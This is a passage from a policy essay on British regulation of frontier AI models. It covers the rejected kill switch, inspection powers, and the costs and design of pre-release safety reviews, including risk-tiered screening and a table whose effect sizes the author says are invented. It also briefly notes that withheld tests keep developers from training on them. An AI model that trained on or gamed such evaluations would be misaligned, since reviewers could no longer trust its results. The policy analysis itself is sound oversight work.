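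Reynolds's argument is strongest against a law that adds a long, separate British review. A company would give up its British customers only if complying cost more than they were worth. If Britain accepted tests that the company had already done for another government, complying would cost little. A company might also launch late in Britain instead of leaving, in which case British users would lose some weeks of access.

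In September the government had also rejected an emergency "kill switch" for dangerous AI, arguing that blocking a model in Britain does little if it remains available elsewhere, according to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This is a good argument about attackers abroad, who would keep their access, but it is weaker when the danger comes from British companies using a faulty model, because a block would stop most of them.

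The government is still seeking powers over AI companies. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that in October it proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect these companies, wherever they are based, and test their platforms. The December statement therefore rules out compulsory testing of every frontier model before release, but perhaps not an inspection when officials are worried about a particular model.

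### Reducing the cost of a review

A regulator can make a review less burdensome without lowering its thresholds. The table applies four ways to do this to the first example, with *s* at zero. The size of each effect is invented.

| Method | Assumed effect | Break-even value of *p* |
|---|---|---|
| None | Four weeks, half of faults fixed | 0.80 percent |
| Fixed deadline | Three weeks, 45 percent of faults fixed | 0.67 percent |
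| Shared testing tools | Three weeks, half of faults fixed | 0.60 percent |
| Limited early access | Four weeks, but each week costs half as much | 0.40 percent |
| Tiers by risk | 1.3 weeks on average, 45 percent of faults fixed | 0.29 percent |

A fixed deadline stops a review from dragging on and lets companies plan, but it can also lead reviewers to hurry decisions. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the analysis, but the risk is plausible. A regulator could reduce it by letting reviewers extend the deadline once, for a short fixed period and with written reasons.

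Shared testing tools save each developer from building its own. A government could supply ready-made hacking tests, secure computers to run them on and marked documents for checking filters. Small developers would benefit most. Reviewers should withhold some tests so that developers cannot train on them. A mistake in a shared tool could also affect every review that uses it.

Limited early access lets some people use the model while the review continues. Sexton would begin with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure, which would recover much of the defensive value lost to delay. He also wants decisions to block or release a model to be temporary and reversible where possible. This is easy with a hosted model. A developer planning to publish weights could offer hosted access first, since giving copies of the weights to a hundred organisations would make a leak likely.

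A regulator can also restrict what a model is used for instead of who uses it. Lotz reports that Anthropic plans to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to improve later models. This delays the use that worries the company most without requiring customers to wait longer.

Tiers save the most time in this example because most models skip the full review. The figures assume that every model gets a half-week screening and one in five goes on to a four-week full review, for an average of 1.3 weeks. The screening sends 90 percent of the faulty models to the full review, which fixes half of them. If the screening sent only 30 percent, the break-even value of *p* would rise to 0.87 percent, worse than giving every model the full review. A regulator should therefore give the full review to a few randomly chosen models that passed the screening,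 to find out how many faults it misses.
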